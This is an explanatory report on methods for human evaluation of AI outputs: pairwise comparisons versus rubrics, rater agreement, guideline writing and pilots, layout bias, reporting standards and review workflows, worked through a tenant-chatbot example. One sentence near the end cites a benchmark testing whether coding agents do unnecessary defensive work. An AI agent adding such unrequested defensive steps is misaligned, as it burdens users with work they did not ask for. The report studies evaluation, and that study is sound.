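Simply deducting points for length can penalise good answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models with a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a correct one stretched to about 480. One model scored the longer correct answer above the shorter one, but some of the strongest recent models overcorrected and scored it lower. A length penalty could likewise hurt version B for explaining why location matters. It is safer to check whether B still wins in pairs of similar length.

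Confident or polished writing may also win votes that the content doesn't deserve. The best evidence from experts is *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS had a Bradley–Terry strength of 0.82 and Meta's Llama 3.3 had −0.53, which implies that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS 79% of the time. Yet 18.0% of GPT-OSS's harmlessness scores were failures, compared with 6.8% of Llama's. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so these figures can't establish which is safer, but they are a good reason not to read a preference ranking as a safety ranking.

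When Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict clinicians' choices, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the variation than accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer, so this result doesn't mean that style fooled the clinicians. The researchers suggest that persuasive presentation plays a part, but they didn't test this by changing how confident an answer sounded while keeping its content the same. The tenant project could run this test by having a writer make 50 responses sound more certain without changing their facts, then counting how often raters prefer the altered version.

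Pairwise comparisons may be especially vulnerable to features that appeal to judges but have nothing to do with quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added such features to responses evaluated by AI judges. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores, perhaps because a small irrelevant difference is enough to decide between two close responses. People may behave similarly, though this experiment tested only AI judges.

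### GDPval's expert comparisons

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually expensive example of pairwise comparison. It tested models on professional work that takes an expert about seven hours on average. The public part has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks and produced their own finished work for each.

A grader from the same occupation saw the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and wrote a detailed justification. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. The researchers removed model names from the filenames, but the blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and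 Grok occasionally named itself.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that 2025 test, won or tied against the human professional 47.6% of the time. According to the written justifications, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The researchers then gave GPT-5 new instructions, which included turning its files into images and checking the layout before submitting them, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

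Other experts also reviewed a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of verdicts, including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", and judged it better than the human's in about 23%.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave a verdict $H$ the value 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders was the average of

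$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. By this measure experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two people tossing coins, with no ties, would reach 50%. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, and the researchers marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. They still recommend expert graders.

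### Why MKA's raters almost always agreed

Singh and colleagues used the same agreement formula a year later and got a very different result. They took one AI output for each of 50 MKA tasks, and three experts independently marked each selected rubric criterion as met or not met.

| | GDPval | MKA |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the expert | Which piece of work is better? | Does this work meet this criterion? |
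| Agreement between experts | 71% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between automatic grader and experts | 66% | 96.2% |

An MKA criterion states the value, tolerance or feature that the rater should find, so the expert only has to look for it. A GDPval grader had to decide how much a calculation error matters compared with an ugly slide, and two good professionals can reasonably differ about that. The higher agreement on MKA therefore does not show that Google found better raters than OpenAI. Singh and colleagues themselves say that near-unanimity should be expected from objective checks.

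Similarly, in the tenant example, if three housing lawyers check whether version A gives a 30-day deadline, they will all say yes. If they instead choose between A and another response with a different fault, they may split two to one, even though their competence hasn't changed.

In MKA, most of the difficult judgment came earlier, when a professional chose the criteria and weights. A second expert reviewed each task, but the 99.8% measures only how consistently people applied the finished list, not whether two experts would have written the same one.

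*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers at UCLA used a detailed scheme to get raters to agree on how violent television programmes were. Agreement was high, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping that few viewers would have accepted.

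### What checkable facts leave out

A rubric of checkable facts can miss whether an argument is persuasive, whether a document is pleasant to use, and any fault that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Two results on the GDPval tasks hint at this. In the original study, human graders liked GPT-5's work more after it began checking its pages as images. Singh and colleagues later ran Gemini 4 Carbon on the tasks with and without its tool for viewing images, and an automatic grader using GDPval's published rubrics gave nearly the same score, 88.1% with the tool and 88.2% without. The models and instructions differed, so this isn't a clean test, but it's plausible that appearance affects people's comparisons of two documents more than it affects rubric scores.

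*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring and pairwise judgment more directly, by having the same pool of practising lawyers use both on the same 30 legal tasks. The researchers varied Claude Opus 4.6's instructions to produce work at three intended levels of quality for each task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the comparisons averaged 0.908 and the rubric scores 0.150. Individual judgments were noisier than these averages suggest, as comparisons favoured the better work 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. Combining many comparisons of the same three levels largely removed the noise.

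This is strong evidence against assuming that a rubric is the more rigorous choice, but it has limits. The intended quality levels came from instructions to one model, and if the better work was also longer or more polished, raters who liked length or polish would also have ranked the work in the intended order. The result also applies only to the rubrics that the lawyers received, and better rubrics might do better.

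Evaluators can both compare outputs and score them. In *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), experts compared answers to research questions and also scored from 0 to 4 how fully each answer covered each rubric item, which allows partial credit. The experts agreed on the better answer 84% of the time. An automatic judge matched their choices 71% of the time when it chose directly, and 74% when its judgment also included rubric coverage.

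### Changing the rubric

Clients often try to improve a rubric by splitting it into more criteria or adding examples. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on student essays and chatbot responses to instructions. They kept existing human ratings and changed only the rubrics given to two automatic graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They measured agreement by how often a grader and the human raters put two items in the same order, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none beyond chance.

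GPT-4o agreed more with people on the essays when it was given context and three scored examples and was asked about each criterion separately. Its agreement on word choice in one set rose from 0.439 to 0.554, but its agreement on content in another set rose only from 0.696 to 0.698. Llama sometimes did worse when given the examples.

Asking about criteria one at a time made the most difference for the chatbot responses. When GPT-4o answered all the yes-or-no criteria together, it answered "yes" too often, and agreement was 0.167. Separate questions raised agreement to 0.464, but a single overall score reached 0.536. Splitting a judgment into parts therefore didn't reliably improve agreement.

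Part of the difficulty is combining the marks for separate criteria into an overall judgement. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Under that rule, neither tenant response is better, because A answers more directly and B does better on everything else. The weighted total of the same marks gives B 83% and A 17%. For the chatbot responses, the researchers used the share of criteria met, which treats every criterion as equally important.

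The human raters kept their original rubrics, so we can't tell from the experiment whether examples or separate questions would make people agree more. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old models now, so a client with a newer grader should repeat the test. On overall scores for the chatbot responses, the graders matched people better where all three human raters had agreed. This probably holds for newer graders too, because a grader can't closely match a human standard if the humans don't share one.

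### Mixing ratings and comparisons

A client with 40 candidate versions of its chatbot may want to find only the best two. Comparing versions at random would waste effort on pairs where both are poor. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) propose a method that mixes thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons under a fixed budget.

Each candidate has an unknown quality $\theta$, and a thumbs-up becomes more likely the further that quality lies above a threshold $\theta_0$. Comparisons depend on the gap between two candidates:

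$$P(\text{thumbs-up for } i) = \Phi(\beta_0(\theta_i-\theta_0)), \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi(\beta_1(\theta_i-\theta_j))$$

Here $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ describe how accurate people are at each task. After every answer, the software updates its estimates of all the candidates, then selects the rating or comparison that should most reduce serious mistakes around the cutoff per unit of budget. Near the end, it switches to questions that could immediately improve the final selection.

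Goldberger and Rudi tested the method on simulated raters, who were right 75% of the time on ratings and 85% on comparisons. A comparison cost two or three times as much as a rating, and the budget covered four ratings per candidate. In the detailed example of 40 candidates, the method spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, then gradually moved to comparisons between candidates near the cutoff.

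Using ratings alone made the average loss in quality 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as using a mixture of ratings and comparisons. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. When the cost rose to three times as much, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture.

A client without the software can get much of the benefit by spending half the budget on ratings and half on comparisons. For example, if a rating costs 1 and a comparison costs 3, a budget of 160 for 40 candidates pays for 80 ratings and 26 comparisons. The full method beat this even split in 22 of 24 simulated settings, by up to 29%. But the method's software still chose which candidates to rate or compare under the even split, so a person choosing by hand would probably do worse.

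The method also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how accurate the raters are. When the simulated raters were much more accurate than estimated, the loss was 41% and 74% higher in the two larger settings than with a correct estimate. No real raters took part, so a client should try the method on a small project first. It has no benefit when there are only two versions to choose between.

### Matching the form to the job

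A client can choose a form by working through the following steps.

1. **Start from the decision.** To choose between two versions, use pairwise comparisons and allow ties. To decide whether a version is good enough to release, use scores or error marking, because the winner of a comparison may still be bad. To find out what to fix, use error marking. To train a model or test many later versions on the same questions, consider a rubric.

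2. **Sort the qualities by how much they depend on the person judging.** Kraus and Kroll distinguish content that anyone can count, patterns that guidelines can define but that still leave doubtful cases, and judgments that draw on personal experience or belief. A word limit belongs in a rubric, or in software. An unsupported legal claim suits error marking by a lawyer, who can also handle doubtful cases. Whether a reply is patronising suits comparisons or scores from many tenants.

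3. **Work out the time for the whole project.** Against the lawyer's 67 hours for comparing all 400 pairs, writing 400 rubrics at 20 minutes each takes about 133 hours before anyone has graded a response. The rubrics cost too much for a single choice between A and B, but may pay for themselves if the client expects to test a new version every month.

4. **Try a second form on a sample.** Raters can judge 40 of the 400 pairs by both comparison and rubric. If B wins the comparisons and A wins the rubric totals, somebody should read those pairs before the client pays for the rest. The rubric may lack an important criterion, or the raters may be rewarding length or confidence.

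Under these steps, the lawyers mark errors in A and B, and the generalists make a pairwise comparison, with ties allowed and the order randomised. If any output with a serious legal error automatically loses, B wins on the deposit question even if every generalist likes A's reassuring tone.

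## Writing the guidelines and testing them

The rule that a response with a serious legal error loses the comparison works only if the lawyers agree on what counts as serious. One lawyer might count any wrong sentence, and another only mistakes that could cost a tenant money. The client has to define the term in the guidelines, then test whether the raters understand it as intended.

### What goes into the document

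In *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) collected 227 sets of guidelines from papers at three language-technology conferences, and their annotators found defects in 77% of the sets. The most common defects were vague task definitions and unexplained rating criteria. Crowdworkers using one set had to choose the caption that was more "descriptive and/or figurative", with no way to decide between a descriptive caption and a figurative one except by guessing.

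A usable document has roughly six parts:

| Part | What it settles | In the tenant project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the client will do with the ratings | Choose between two versions of a chatbot |
| Definitions | What counts under each criterion, and what each label or score means | When a legal statement is "unsupported" |
| Priority | Which criterion wins when two conflict | A serious legal error outweighs tone |
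| Borderline cases | How to decide near the line, and why | A deadline that applies only in some places |
| When to skip | When no answer is better than a guess | The tenant names a country whose law the lawyer doesn't know |
| What to ignore | Real features that shouldn't affect the rating | Spelling mistakes in the tenant's question |

Authors easily forget the last two. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoScore2*, had people score AI-generated videos from 1 to 5 on visual quality, match with the prompt, and physical plausibility. They told raters to skip a video that was entirely black or unrecognisable. They also told them to ignore small extra details that weren't in the prompt, and not to count an absurd prompt against the video when judging whether it looked plausible. For visual quality, a 5 meant the video was nearly as good as real footage, and a 1 meant the rater could hardly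 identify the subject or the motion.

Adding rules to guidelines doesn't always improve them. Ruan and colleagues also count needless complexity as a defect, and give the example of instructions to score each sentence of a summary and add up the scores. This method can't measure coherence, which depends on how the sentences fit together.

### A passage for the lawyers

Suppose the client's first draft reads:

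> Mark every false statement about the law. Call the error serious if it could harm the tenant.

A lawyer who practises where the deposit deadline is 30 days sees nothing false in version A's answer and marks nothing. A lawyer from elsewhere marks it. Both have followed the instruction. "Could harm" is not much better, because almost any legal error could harm somebody. A repaired version might read:

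> Mark a statement about the law if it is false, or if it is true only in some places and the response doesn't say which, even if it is true where you practise. Call the error serious if a tenant who relied on it could lose money, a home or a legal right. For example, if we don't know where the tenant lives, mark "Your landlord must return the money within 30 days" as unsupported and serious, because the tenant may plan around the wrong date and miss the real deadline for a claim. If you don't know the law of the place the tenant names, skip the question. Ignore tone, which other raters judge.

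Now both lawyers should mark the deadline. The example includes the reason so that they can apply the same thinking to notice periods and rent increases.

### One standard or the rater's own view

The repaired passage imposes the client's definition, but for other questions the client may want raters to use their own judgment. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive instructions, which impose one standard, from descriptive instructions, which invite personal judgment. They argue that a project should explicitly choose one, because mixing them produces data that neither reflects a policy consistently nor measures opinion properly.

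Their experiment randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance (1 is complete) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

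The group given the short definition was supposed to apply a standard, but its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. So a client that writes a two-line definition and asks people to apply it will probably collect personal opinions and mistake them for judgements based on its policy.

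Coyne's extension model needs one standard. A client that wants to know whether tenants feel patronised should ask "Did this reply feel patronising to you?" with little further guidance, because worked examples would influence how tenants feel about the reply. The lawyers need a mixture of the two approaches, because the client can define "serious" for them but has to rely on their knowledge of the law.

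When raters all apply one standard, a disagreement may mean the guidelines lack a rule, so someone should review it. If raters give their personal views instead, the label alone doesn't show whether a disagreement is a real difference of opinion or a careless click. Surveying opinion properly also takes many people. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected ratings from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts.

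Later work supports the main result. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts by whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.27. After they wrote clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases, they labelled the texts again and agreement rose to 0.64. This was a favourable test, because the three of them had written the rules and had already seen the texts. But most of the recent AI models they tested also came closer to the human labels with the new rules, so the clearer text probably explains some of the improvement. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

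Training annotators does little to make up for a rule missing from the guidelines. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussion, but reliability was still a problem. The paper concludes that guidelines must specify whether to label explicit evaluations, implied ones or both. The annotators were also working in a second language, which may partly explain the reliability problem.

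Some cases stay doubtful however good the rules are. A client could order raters to treat every doubtful statement as harmless, and agreement would go up, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that the labels may then no longer measure what the client cares about. They suggest reporting a range instead. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if response $i$ contains a serious error and 0 if not, and let $A_i$ be 1 if the case is ambiguous. The true error rate $\theta$ over $N$ responses then satisfies

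$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(1-A_i)Y_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[(1-A_i)Y_i + A_i\big]$$

Suppose the lawyers find a clear serious error in 60 of version A's 400 responses and can't settle another 40. A's error rate is between 15% and 25%. If B has 20 clear errors and 28 doubtful cases, its rate is between 5% and 12%, and B is safer however the doubtful cases turn out.

### How instructions bias the answers

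Worked examples help raters, but people also copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of test questions that crowdworkers had written for AI models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one wording pattern, and about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote had the same pattern. In one dataset, 36% of the examples contained the phrase "What is the name", as did roughly 59% of the workers' questions.

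The examples seem to contribute to these patterns, because the dominant pattern became much less common when Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any. Including more examples didn't reliably help, as workers also amplified the pattern in several datasets whose instructions had relatively many. The researchers recommend varied examples, ideally a different random selection for each worker from a growing pool, and checks for repeated wording during collection.

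Those workers were writing rather than rating, so the finding applies most directly to professionals who write rubrics and model answers. Raters probably learn from examples in a similar way. If every worked case in the tenant guidelines is about a deadline, lawyers may focus on deadlines and miss a wrong statement about eviction. Generalists may conclude that the client wants length if the longer response wins in every example.

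The layout of the task matters even if the wording stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 people the same definitions and randomly assigned them to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
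| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Every tweet for hate speech, then every tweet for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Every tweet for offensive language, then every tweet for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Across the layouts, the highest rate of hate speech labels was a quarter above the lowest. When people went through all their tweets twice, they used each label less on the second pass than others had on the first, possibly because they were tired. These results don't show which layout is right, but they do mean that a client shouldn't compare error rates from before and after a screen redesign.

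Task design affects AI models as well. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under 12 designs. A model's labels were very consistent when it repeated one design (0.91, corrected for chance) and less so when the design changed (0.76). The share of tweets labelled had a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points across the models' designs and about 3 points across the five human layouts. This comparison is rough because the models' designs included changes that the people never faced, such as labelling six tweets at once. Repeating one layout can't show how that layout affects the labels, so the tenant project could ask half its pilot raters about errors before overall preference and the other half afterwards.

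### The pilot loop

A pilot tests the guidelines before the client pays for the main work. The details vary between projects, but a sound pilot works as follows.

1. **Read the draft for known defects.** *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of AI models, recommends checking a draft against the eight defect types of Ruan and colleagues. A person revises it, then an AI model looks for remaining problems. People need to handle ethical problems and unconscious bias themselves.

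2. **Have several people label the same items independently.** If they talk first, they will fill the gaps in conversation and the client won't see them. At least one should be someone who had no part in writing the text.

3. **Discuss every disagreement.** The group should decide whether a rater slipped, the guidelines lack a rule, or the item is truly ambiguous.

4. **Put the decisions in the document.** Raters who join later weren't at the meeting.

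5. **Repeat with new items.** Agreement on the old ones may only show that people remember the discussion.

6. **Freeze the text.** Nakamura and colleagues would stop when clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements. The client then gives the document a version number and uses it unchanged.

For the tenant project, three lawyers might try the revised passage on 40 extra questions and disagree about claims such as "repainting after three years is ordinary wear". That claim holds in most places but not all, so they should mark it under the passage as written, but by that standard they would mark nearly every sentence. The client could add: "Leave a general principle unmarked if it holds in most places. Always mark an exact deadline or amount if the rule varies and the response doesn't say where it applies." Version A's answer to the deposit question would then have one mark, for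 the deadline.

Pilots often use about 50 items, as did the one described in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026). In the main work that followed, five people labelled each item, and all five gave different labels only about 1% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the revised guidelines were clear. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because if there were five labels to choose from, five people picking at random would all differ only about 4% of the time.

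In *VideoScore2*, 15 raters went through pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos each and got feedback from reviewers. The paper then reports two trials of 30 videos each. Raters' scores for visual quality were all within one point of each other on 28 videos in one trial and 29 in the other. For match with the prompt, the number fell from 28 in the first trial to 24 in the second. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and with so few videos the drop may be chance, but a client that saw it in a pilot should review the six videos where scores differed by more than one point before going on. During the main work, the researchers checked 10% to 20% of the ratings and sent back inconsistent work.

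#### The "reasonable client" standard

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had raters judge AI systems' attempts at 240 freelance projects, including architecture, video and game development. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards. They replaced the rubrics with one question: would a reasonable client accept this as the work they had commissioned, and is it at least as good as the original freelancer's work?

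This is still a single standard, because raters are supposed to set their own taste aside. Training videos and documents made it more concrete by showing raters common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in images. Raters also learned to allow a "zone of acceptable error", which let the AI system leave out something minor if the freelancer had too. For fewer than 20 projects, a note listed parts of the freelancer's work to ignore, for example because the researchers had dropped those features from the brief. Mazeika and colleagues kept revising the instructions and auditing raters until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset. The final version reached 94.4% agreement.

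That agreement rate is weak evidence that the raters were reliable, because nearly all the AI work failed. The best system in that 2025 test succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. If two raters each passed a random 3% of the work, they would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' follow-up checks are better evidence. They checked every pass by hand and re-evaluated 50 random cases, finding no acceptable work that raters had rejected.

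Raters could also see which work was the human reference. Ruan and colleagues list this as a source of bias, since people may assume that the reference is better, and GDPval's researchers tried to hide which work was human. Knowing this probably mattered little when so many AI files were corrupt or incomplete, but it would matter more for close decisions. Mazeika and colleagues also expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex. Anyone who reuses their instructions on current systems should run a new pilot.

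### Ratings from an earlier version

Even after a good pilot, raters will meet cases in the main work that nobody foresaw, and clients sometimes order changes. If the lawyers have finished 150 of the 400 questions when the client decides that a wrong notice period is always serious, those 150 will have been rated under a different rule from the remaining 250.

The client should store the guideline version with every rating. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) has raters also record the guideline they used for each label. With that record, the client could find every mark made under the old rule on serious errors and have a lawyer review it again. But a lawyer who saw no problem with a notice period left no mark and cited no rule, so the client also has to search the 150 pairs of responses for notice periods.

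If a change is too broad for such a search, the client can have raters redo a random sample of the old items, say 30. If hardly any answers change, the client can reasonably keep the rest and report the check. If many change, the client should have the old items rated again or leave the old ratings out of the total. Either way, the client should keep the original ratings and decide on the new rule without looking at whether it helps A or B. Raters also need to judge both responses to a question under the same version of the guidelines, since otherwise B could win because the rules changed between the two readings.

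Old items don't need to be rated again after a small clarification to the guidelines if it only describes what all the raters were already doing, though it is worth checking a few of those items to make sure they were.

### What others need to see

A reader told only that "raters preferred B" can't know whether those raters had two lines of instructions or ten pages. Only 30% of the papers with human evaluation that Ruan and colleagues found from 2020 to 2022 released their guidelines.

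A newer audit found somewhat more disclosure, though it used different criteria and a different sample. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer AI-written texts, and checked each for 20 kinds of information. The median paper reported seven and none reported all 20, although the researchers expected most studies to be able to report 15 or 16.

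| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for the task | About half |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |

These figures are generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. They piloted their own checklist in four rounds. In each round, two of them independently applied the draft to five papers and then revised it. Three more raters then trained for three weeks, and the researchers clarified more definitions during this training.

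They also offer a model paragraph to show that good reporting can be brief. It covers how they developed the checklist, who the raters were, what training the raters had, how well they agreed, and where to find the guidelines and screenshots. However, it gives agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while the paper's methods section gives 81%. A summary doesn't replace releasing the guidelines and the individual ratings, which let readers check such figures.

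STREAM is the closest thing AI developers have to a reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. It covers tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Under STREAM, developers should publish an example question and response, and explain how they created the grading criteria and checked their quality. If people did the grading, the report should describe who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. Most of this would also suit the tenant project. STREAM sets standards only for reporting, so a developer could meet them all with a badly designed test, but readers would be more likely to notice the flaws.

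When details of a weapons test are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the published report. A client that wants to keep its rating guidelines secret for commercial reasons could similarly let an outside reviewer read them and publish an opinion.

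## Dividing the work among writers, raters, reviewers and leads

Once the guidelines are ready, the client has to decide how many people handle each item and who can overrule whom. One housing lawyer could write all the rubrics for the tenant project and compare all the pairs in about 200 hours, but nobody would notice the lawyer's mistakes. Larger projects divide these steps among different people.

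### From the prompt to the graded response

For *You Could Be Next* (The Verge, March 2026), the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Some write rubrics, some grade those rubrics, and some grade chatbot responses against them. Others use a rubric to write a "golden output", the response an ideal chatbot would give. Some also write out every step towards the golden output in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, for a model to imitate. On some projects the client wants rubrics only for prompts that its model can't yet handle, so workers first have to find a prompt that makes the model fail.

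Projects divide these jobs differently. A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya wrote the prompt, the ideal response and the rubric, which took several hours per task. Other workers then reviewed the result. Mercor also runs "world-building" projects, in which a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-plays a workplace and produces a hundred or more documents. A different team uses the documents to write requests that the model fails to fulfil, along with new rubrics and golden outputs.

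If the tenant client wants rubrics for monthly tests of its chatbot, it might divide the work like this:

| Job | Produces | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | A tenant's question that the current chatbot gets wrong | The criteria for a good response |
| Rubric writer | Criteria and weights for that question | Responses from later versions |
| Rubric checker | Corrections to the criteria | How graders interpret them |
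| Model-answer writer | A response that meets every criterion | Whether tenants find it useful |
| Grader | A mark for each criterion | Why each criterion is there |

The client saves money because lawyers do only the steps that need a lawyer, and a vendor can train someone to grade in less time than it takes to train them for all five jobs. Separating the jobs also exposes unclear wording in the rubric, because its writers know what they meant and may not notice that someone else could read it differently. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which tests whether coding agents do unnecessary defensive work, had two experts build and validate the tasks and two others label what the agents did.

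But misunderstandings can then go unnoticed. Suppose the lawyer writes the criterion "mentions the tenant's location", meaning that the response should explain that the rules depend on where the tenant lives. A response begins, "Wherever you live, your landlord has 30 days." The grader marks the criterion as met because the sentence mentions location. The lawyer would spot the problem at once but never sees the response. Graders could report such cases in a comment field, but that helps only if a rubric writer is still on the project to read them.

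Workers who don't know a task's purpose also have less information for deciding doubtful cases. One of Dzieza's interviewees marked when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking, to the millisecond. Many clips included someone interjecting "huh" or "I see" while talking to a chatbot, so he guessed that the client wanted more natural conversation. If he had known the purpose, he could have worked out whether to mark a cough.

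### Checking the rubrics

A bad criterion does more harm than a wrong rating on one item because it affects every response graded with it. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), an AI model flagged criteria that looked ambiguous or combined several demands. An expert then decided whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete each one. An independent reviewer then reran the AI check and dealt with anything it still flagged. Rubrics typically needed two or three rounds. In the tenant project, this process would split "distinguishes wear from damage and suggests an itemised list" into two criteria, since a response can do one without the other.

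In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), which covers medical consultations, three experts separately voted to keep or delete each criterion and suggested changes. A criterion needed two votes to be kept. This prevents one expert's quirks from shaping the rubric, but a vote on existing criteria can't add a missing one. The tenant rubric had no criterion for unsupported deadlines, and all three lawyers on a panel could approve its four criteria without noticing. Checkers should therefore read a few real responses and look for faults that the rubric doesn't penalise.

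### Review, voting and adjudication compared

Clients can check ratings in several ways. In review, one rater answers and a reviewer checks the answer. In voting, several raters answer separately and the most common answer is used. In adjudication, raters also answer separately, but another person, usually a senior one, decides the cases where they disagree.

Suppose each of the 400 tenant pairs has a correct answer under the guidelines, raters have to choose A or B, and each rater gets 10% wrong. A single rater leaves 40 wrong answers. A reviewer who catches 60% of them fixes 24 and leaves 16. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 3% of the 360 correct answers, that adds about 11 errors, for a total of about 27.

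More generally, if the rater's error rate is $e$, the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the errors, and the reviewer spoils a share $s$ of the correct answers, the error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Review improves the data only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce, which requires $ec > (1-e)s$. This reviewer therefore helps only when the rater is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. If a better rater made 16 mistakes in 400, there would be about 18 after the same reviewer's changes.

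If three independent raters are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time by Condorcet's formula, which leaves about 11 of the 400 pairs wrong. With adjudication, the client might start with two raters and have an adjudicator settle their disagreements. Both raters would be wrong on about 4 pairs, and nobody would notice these errors because the raters agree. They would disagree on about 72 pairs. If the adjudicator gets 95% of those right, about 4 more stay wrong, for a total of about 8.

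If the adjudicator were no more accurate than the raters, 11 errors would remain, the same number as with a three-person vote, because a third vote can affect the result only when the first two differ. The client would still pay for 872 judgments instead of 1,200.

These results depend on raters making different mistakes. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) points out that majority voting assumes the answers are independent and equally reliable. Suppose instead that half of each rater's errors come from an ambiguous guideline that every rater misreads in the same way. They are then all wrong on the same 20 pairs, and each makes about 20 other mistakes independently. Voting removes nearly all the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones, so about 23 answers stay wrong.

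| Arrangement | Judgments bought | Wrong if errors are independent | Wrong if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| One rater, then a reviewer | 800 | 27 | 39 |
| Three raters and a vote | 1,200 | 11 | 23 |
| Two raters, with an adjudicator for disagreements | About 870 or fewer | 8 | 23 |

The figure of 39 applies if the reviewer misreads the guidelines the same way the rater does. An adjudicator might read them correctly but would never see the 20 shared mistakes, because the raters agree on those pairs. Even five votes per pair would leave more than 20 pairs wrong.

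Voting therefore doesn't make up for bad guidelines. If the client found and fixed the ambiguity, a single rater would leave about 21 errors and cost a third as much as three raters, who would leave slightly more errors using the ambiguous guidelines.

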